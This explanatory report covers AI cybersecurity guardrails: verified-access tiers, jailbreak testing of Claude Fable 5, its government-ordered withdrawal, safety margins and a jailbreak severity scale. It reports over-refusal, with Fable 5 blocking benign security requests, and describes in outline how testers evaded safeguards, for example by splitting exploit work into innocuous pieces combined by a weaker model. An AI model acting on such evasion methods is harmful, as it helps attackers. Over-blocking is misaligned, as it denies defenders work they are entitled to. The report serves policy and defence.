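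Sharing intelligence helps providers trace attackers who move between them. Anthropic says it passes information to authorities, victims and other companies, and it publishes technical traces such as internet addresses and domain names. In the other direction, researchers who had investigated Russia's Wagner Group tipped off Anthropic about an account producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic.

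Published traces of a group, such as its files and addresses, can go out of date quickly. One espionage group, which Anthropic links to Russia, used agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild the malware until it was no longer detected. Knowledge of how a group organises its work probably stays useful for longer than these traces do.

### Access for verified professionals

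If professional testers cause most of the false alarms, a provider can check who they are and relax its guardrails for them. In the earlier example, if three quarters of the 2,000 testers registered, the number of unexplained flags would fall from about 2,010 to 510. Registered testers would also face fewer refusals.

OpenAI began such a programme in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*). In August it introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*). Anthropic moved from one level of access to three in October. The table compares the current rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* with those OpenAI publishes for Daybreak.

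| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive tier | Defense Access, for individuals and organisations | Daybreak Blue, for individuals and organisations |
| What it unlocks | Malware analysis, incident response and checking whether flaws are real, on models that include Claude Mythos | Similar work with fewer refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Offensive tier | Red Team Access, for organisations only, with up to 75 users | Daybreak Red, for approved organisations |
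| What it unlocks | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Similar work, with the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber and fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Further access | Specialized Access for testing systems such as power grids, with up to 25 users | GPT-6 Cyber, with separate approval |

Anthropic and OpenAI differ mainly in what their defensive tiers provide. Anthropic gives defensive-tier members the Mythos models and adjusts the safeguards to the tier. OpenAI reserves its specialised models, and fewer refusals on its Astra models, for Daybreak Red, so an individual researcher gets less from OpenAI than from Anthropic.

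For the offensive tier, Anthropic asks for evidence that others can check. A testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or recent credit for finding a flaw. A small firm without these must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply a recent contract, report or client reference. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

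Neither programme removes every guardrail. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data at every tier. OpenAI limits members to systems they own or have explicit permission to test. But a verified tester can still lie about a target. Anthropic requires in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but this requirement relies on the applicant's word. Limiting the agent's network access to a list of approved targets would be a stronger check.

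Verified access is also spreading to biology. Anthropic promised professional researchers a separate access route when it loosened Fable 5's biology classifier in August, and it has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program with more permissive safeguards. Verification may be harder to rely on here because one dishonest member could do far more damage.

### Who gets left out

Independent researchers can apply only for the defensive tiers, even if they are as skilled as the staff of a large firm. They also need a paid account, and OpenAI requires them to use a physical security key. Daybreak is not available in every region. OpenAI says its support staff cannot overrule a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

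An earlier version of the rules for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons Anthropic may reject an organisation, including its legal environment, the risk that someone could force it to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are reasonable, but they can exclude honest defenders because of where they live or whom they work for.

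Model refusals can also delay defenders. Cisco Talos reports that when attackers broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July 2026, the company's main cloud model refused to analyse the forensic data, which slowed the response. OALABS triggered several of Claude's policy blocks while building a tool to study its attacker's logs. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, so a security team has to apply before an emergency. The owner of a small website may never have heard of these programmes and is unlikely to apply in advance.

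### Stolen and dishonest accounts

Verified accounts attract thieves because they have weaker guardrails and a good reputation. The attacker in the OALABS case was using a Claude Code installation that had been copied whole from a software developer's server after a break-in in February 2026. His files also contained other stolen installations. If the developer had been a verified security tester, the attacker's claim to be doing authorised tests would have matched the account.

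Both companies have tightened their login rules for this reason. Anthropic requires members to replace API keys at least every seven days, and from December 15, 2026, it will no longer accept them for Defense Access. A thief who stole a weekly key at a random moment could use it for three and a half days on average. That is much less than the three weeks in the earlier case, but more than enough for a three-hour break-in.

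A physical security key stops someone who has only a stolen password. It gives less protection if malware is already running on the user's computer, because the malware can copy signed-in sessions. Anthropic found criminals copying sessions with programs that posed as AI coding tools. The programs kept sending new logins to the attackers even after the victim reset the old ones.

Identity checks can also fail. Anthropic describes a criminal who automated identity verification on financial and shopping sites and stored the resulting accounts for later use. OpenAI had to withdraw Daybreak Blue from some individuals because of a technical fault in its own verification. OpenAI also acknowledges in the programme's application form that it does not expect the programme to prevent all misuse.

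Monitoring therefore matters most for the users with the widest access. Anthropic requires data retention for its verified members but exempts organisations that already have permission to use Fable or Mythos without data retention, so for now some of the accounts with the weakest guardrails may also leave the least evidence.

### Moving to open-weight models

An attacker blocked by a provider can switch to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The attacker can retrain the model to stop refusing, or download a version with the refusals already removed. If the attacker runs the model on their own computer, no company can screen the requests, store the traffic or suspend the account.

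Talos observed a Spanish-speaking attacker looking for flaws in small applications inside the messaging service Telegram. He spent a long time trying to persuade a model that kept refusing, then switched to an uncensored one, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, his agent copied a database with more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records.

OALABS argues against stricter refusals because the attacker it describes could probably have done the same work with a less restrictive model, such as China's Kimi, while honest testers would lose a tool they depend on. This argument is convincing for ordinary attacks on badly protected websites, since the attacker needed only a good enough model.

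The argument is weaker for attacks that require the strongest models, and criminals' behaviour suggests that they value these models. Anthropic describes a market in stolen Claude keys and fake resellers, and a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. People who could get equally good results from a free model would have little reason to go to this trouble, although a stolen key also saves them the cost of computing and hides their identity.

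The benefit of blocking an attacker depends on how much better the provider's model is than the best one the attacker can run without restrictions, and that gap changes with each release. A block that forces attackers onto a much weaker model today may only inconvenience them once an open-weight model catches up, yet it would still hinder honest users as much as before. Providers would have to review their restrictions regularly and relax those that no longer deny attackers any capability. Potential victims need defences that work whichever model the attacker uses.

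## How are guardrails tested, and what did the Claude Fable 5 case show?

To decide how strict its guardrails should be, a provider has to know how well they hold up against someone trying to break them. The easiest test is to run a list of known jailbreaks and count how many get through, but this test is also the most likely to make a weak guardrail look strong.

### Why a list of old attacks overstates safety

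Developers train against public jailbreaks, so blocking a list of them mainly shows that the guardrail recognises those attacks. A real attacker who gets blocked will reword the request, combine techniques or split up the task, so an adaptive test has to let testers do the same. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper from October 2025, found that attacks tailored to each defence got past most of the defences it examined, many of which had looked strong in earlier tests.

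Claude Fable 5 underwent both kinds of test before Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's system card, an outside partner sent the model harmful single-message requests about planning cyberattacks, writing exploits and evading detection. Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the partner added any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacked the same version of the safeguards with its own manual and automated methods. Within a few hours, it developed a jailbreak that got the model to answer single-message requests about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The two groups used different questions, so their results are not strictly comparable, but a company that had tried only the 30 public techniques would have reported an attack success rate of zero.

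A good adaptive test also needs tasks that the model could complete without its guardrails. Otherwise, an attack may fail only because the model wasn't skilled enough. For most of the Fable 5 tests, Anthropic chose tasks that the older Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually finish, such as developing ransomware or compromising a target system.

No test can show that a guardrail is unbreakable. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. Adaptive tests try to measure how long it takes to find a successful prompt, which the proof does not address.

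### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

The damage also depends on how many prohibited requests one jailbreak unlocks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, gives the "Do Anything Now" prompt as an early example of a universal jailbreak. Users of the first ChatGPT could add it to almost any prohibited request and get an answer. A narrow jailbreak works for only one or a few requests.

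Suppose an intrusion involves six steps that the guardrails block, and a skilled attacker needs two days to find a jailbreak for each. The attacker then needs 12 days, and every failed attempt gives the provider another chance to notice. With a universal jailbreak that also takes two days to find, the attacker can carry out all six steps and can reuse it for the next intrusion.

Anthropic also describes a minor kind of jailbreak, which only gets answers to requests that the classifiers block as a precaution, even though they are very unlikely to be harmful. Much of the dispute over Fable 5 was about whether the jailbreak that led to its withdrawal was any worse than that.

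### What the launch tests found

Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5. Its classifiers pass cybersecurity requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. To test them, Anthropic built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 trained only to be helpful. The attacker had up to 400 turns to complete a short offensive task. It could break the task into pieces and, when blocked, return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.

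SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports that the attacker succeeded on 5.4% of the tasks against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8 under its normal safeguards. The rate against Opus 4.7 was 73%. Fable 5's result is a large improvement, but Anthropic says the tasks were mostly simple, sometimes no more than encrypting files on a remote server. Simple tasks are easier to pass off as ordinary work, so the success rate for a complete attack was probably lower. However, a stronger attacker model than Opus 4.7, or a skilled person, might succeed more often.

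People outside the company also attacked the safeguards.

| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two for specific tasks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then sometimes several malicious tool calls in a row, but no reliable completion of a long task |
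| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one attack, and about five looking for a universal one | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No ransomware |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not published | No task completed, but inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |

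The bounty results are the easiest to overrate. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported over 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, but participants spent most of that time attacking Opus 4.8, which had the same classifier as Fable 5 and a different probe. Participants also had no API access, so they could not automate their attacks much, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block, whereas the internal attacker could do both.

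The private bounty did target Fable 5, but 2,000 failed attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.15% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who makes thousands of attempts could still succeed.

The UK institute's result is probably the most informative, because experts attacked the real system. Anthropic had expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The classifiers lasted only hours when attackers wanted answers to single questions, but did much better when they wanted an agent to finish a long task. The institute called its results interim and thought a modified attack might succeed on long tasks too.

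Longer tasks give the classifiers more chances to detect an attack, but detection can come late. In a test of exploit writing with no attempt at evasion, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. Testers therefore need to record what the agent did before it was blocked, as well as whether it was blocked.

### From release to withdrawal and back

Soon after the launch, an AI hacker made the first public claim of a jailbreak, announcing a prompt that supposedly got past the safeguards. Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak (SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*).

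Amazon researchers reported that they had prompted Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated how to exploit one. After learning of the report, the US government ordered Anthropic on June 12, three days after the launch, to keep all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to CNAS, the order was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict an AI model.

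Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique in the report. On June 26 the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the rare answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

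The 99% figure has the same weakness as a list of old attacks, because it covers one technique that Anthropic knew about and had trained against. It does not show how well the classifier would block a reworded version. Even a 1% success rate could let an attacker through after many retries.

### Was the withdrawal justified?

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. When it tested other models on the same vulnerabilities, several less capable ones could find them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially stop all new releases by leading developers, because no provider can prevent every such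 jailbreak.

These tests are good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report were not dangerous, but weaker evidence about the technique itself. Haiku 4.5 can reproduce an easy exploit, but that does not show whether the same prompt could have led Fable 5 to find a much harder vulnerability in other software. Anthropic says that the technique exposed none of the capabilities unique to Mythos, but outsiders can't check this without the full report.

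Anthropic also described the incident as involving only routine defensive work. But its list of restricted uses, published in early July, puts exploit development in a high-risk group that Fable 5 is supposed to block. The one demonstration therefore seems to have gone beyond what the classifiers block purely as a precaution, although any attacker could have got the same result from a weaker model.

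The government's reasoning is harder to assess because the order gave no details of its security concern. CNAS reports that officials said the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner", and that they acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix it and disable access. They had some reason for caution, since Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A broader jailbreak of Fable 5 could therefore have done serious damage.

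In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) reports that reactions to the order were divided. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, thought that Anthropic had brought the order on itself by repeatedly describing its product as a weapon. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "cartoonish". Others saw it as part of a long political quarrel, since President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models.

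The public evidence better supports Anthropic's view of how severe this jailbreak was, but most of that evidence comes from Anthropic. The order was also badly matched to the problem. It banned access based on nationality, but a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, who would have kept access if Anthropic had been able to enforce the ban precisely.

CNAS proposes a standing process in which government bodies reproduce a reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and rate its severity before choosing a response. Testing other models might have settled much of the dispute in this case before anyone lost access. Anthropic has since promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks.

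### The safety margin and its cost

Many users had the opposite complaint about Fable 5, which was that it blocked too much. Its classifiers sort cybersecurity requests into four groups.

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sending out stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests, exploit development, finding flaws that other models can't | Block |
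| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing security updates | Allow |

Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the requests it blocks even though they are probably harmless. These include much of the low-risk group and some benign requests. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

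To see why a margin helps against jailbreaks, suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100, and plainly harmful requests score at least 80. An attacker has a disguise that lowers the score by 30 points. If the classifier blocks everything above 60, a disguised harmful request can drop from 80 to 50 and get through. If it blocks everything above 20, the disguise fails, but the classifier also blocks every harmless request that scores between 20 and 60.

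How large the margin should be depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the cost of allowing a harmful request and *B* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when

*p* · *H* > (1 − *p*) · *B*, or equivalently *p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If allowing a harmful request does 1,000 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one, the threshold is about 0.1%, so the provider should block even a request that is 99.8% likely to be harmless. Anthropic has not published such a ratio, and nobody can measure *H* well for a rare cyberattack. Under the formula, though, some evidence would justify a smaller margin. For example, evidence that weaker models provide the same help would reduce *H*.

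Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average includes biology and other restricted subjects, and it is a poor measure of how the blocks affect particular professions. If security work made up 3% of sessions, the classifiers could interrupt every one of those sessions and the overall rate could still be under 5%.

Security researchers reported frequent interruptions. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti of IBM complained that Fable 5 rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including requests to read a blog post. Security specialist Matt Suiche found that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. The writer at Resilient Cyber used Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks and was switched to Opus 4.8.

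These are individual complaints, not a measured false positive rate, but they are consistent with Anthropic's description of what it had built. The classifier that allowed Fable 5 to return made the problem worse for honest programmers by flagging harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It was a fix for a jailbreak that, in Anthropic's view, had given attackers no advantage.

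### How severe is a jailbreak?

Part of the trouble in June was that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | What gives a high score |
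|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Output that greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on | A technique that works on many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Success with one simple prompt |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | A technique that is already public |

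The sum of the scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the result, for example if the jailbreak revealed a dangerous new flaw in widely used software, but they cannot lower it. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

One of Anthropic's examples is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in a common piece of logging software.

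1. The reviewer asks what the jailbreak adds to existing tools. Today every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell, so capability gain is zero.
2. The scoring stops there. The jailbreak is CJS-0, even if anyone could find it online and use it on the first try.

The same result would have been much more serious in December 2021, when the example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw. At the other end of the scale, a public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.

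If Anthropic's tests of weaker models were right, the outputs in Amazon's report would also score zero for capability gain, and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 unless reviewers raised it. The scale therefore incorporates the argument Anthropic had made against the withdrawal. The argument is reasonable, but the rating then depends heavily on which other models the reviewer tries and on whether the technique could produce something worse than the reported examples.

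Resilient Cyber also objects that companies would be running a scale that rates their own products, and says an independent body such as OWASP would be more credible. It adds that the scale leaves out what the jailbroken system can reach, so a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot would get the same score as the same jailbreak of an agent with access to a company's servers.

The second objection is especially serious for agents. If jmarsh talks the IT-support agent into emailing her a password file, capability gain might be zero because she needs no hacking skill from the model, but the company has still lost its passwords. Anthropic designed CJS for jailbreaks that unlock cyberattack skills, so a company that deploys an agent would need its own rating based on the agent's permissions.

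CNAS had suggested its own four axes a few days earlier. Three roughly correspond to Anthropic's: how universal the jailbreak is, how dangerous the output is and how widely the technique could spread. The fourth, depth, is whether the jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation or a long agentic task. Depth would have covered the UK institute's main finding about Fable 5, which has no obvious place on Anthropic's scale.

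Anthropic modelled CJS on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber points out that organisations used those scores for years to decide what to fix first, although the scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. A company could misuse a CJS score in the same way if it treated the score as a complete measure of risk.

### Fable 5.1 and later models

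Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1. Its system card reports no critical jailbreak of Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. The card describes a critical jailbreak as universal, easy to discover and easy to turn into an attack, so a universal jailbreak that experts needed months to develop might not count as critical.

Anthropic also reran its automated test. The attacker still had 400 calls and could rewind, and software checked whether the attacker had achieved its goal, such as encrypting a victim's files or copying data out of a network. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. Anthropic had replaced some tasks, added others and tightened the grading, so the new results aren't comparable with the 5.4% from June.

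In the most revealing outside test, Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. Its testers never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak. They reported 11 possible successes, one of which turned out to be permitted work.

In the other ten sessions, the testers split the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, without showing Fable 5.1 the target or the overall goal. Six of these sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers got one with the help of a weaker model. In three, the weaker model assembled the exploit from material that Fable 5.1 wrote. In the fourth, which involved Log4Shell, Fable 5.1 wrote some of the parts in separate conversations and ran the script that combined them, while the weaker model supplied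 the part that aimed the attack.

Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results unaided. That is plausible for well-known flaws, but the card reports no test of it. The four sessions show that an attacker can combine a guarded model with a less guarded one. The safeguards blocked the testers when they stated their goal openly.

Other testers had less success. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that could be turned into a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker trained on various strategies. In 200 conversations asking for harmful or dual-use information, it got useful answers to two dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. In 24 scenarios with vulnerable code, the attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify the flaws and sometimes write inputs that demonstrated them, but not to produce a working exploit.

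None of the 24 scenarios counts as a jailbreak, because Anthropic now lets everyone use Fable to look for vulnerabilities in source code. By September, Anthropic therefore allowed much of what Amazon's researchers had needed a special technique to get in June. This change is probably reasonable because many other models can do the same work, but it makes attack success rates harder to compare over time. A provider can lower its rate by allowing more requests as well as by blocking attacks better, so a published rate should be accompanied by the rules in force during testing.

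The change also helped honest users, since Fable 5.1 blocks far less defensive coding than Fable 5 did. It still blocks more than Opus 5. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model is better at cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company's public models still block most cybersecurity work, so professionals who need more have to apply for verified access. Anthropic kept this division between public and verified access when it released Fable 5.2 in November.

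### How do other developers' models compare?

The clearest result for another company's model is from April 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS. When Fable 5 launched, the institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak for it but did not yet have one that worked reliably on long tasks. This suggests that Fable 5's safeguards were stronger, but the institute warned against comparing the times. For Fable 5, it had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks and had only a short period for testing.

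CNAS also thinks attackers had recently become more effective. In February 2026, the institute published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that improves an attack using only the system's visible responses, so attackers can use it on closed models. Trajectory Labs spent about five days trying it on Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards. The team got some answers to single questions and made limited progress on agentic tasks, but found no universal jailbreak. A safeguard that did well in January's tests could have done worse in March without any change to the safeguard.

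OpenAI claims a tenfold increase in blocked activity for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that figure doesn't measure how long the safeguards withstand an attacker who adapts. A fair comparison between companies would have the same attackers spend the same time on the same tasks with each system, and would also count how many harmless requests each system blocks.
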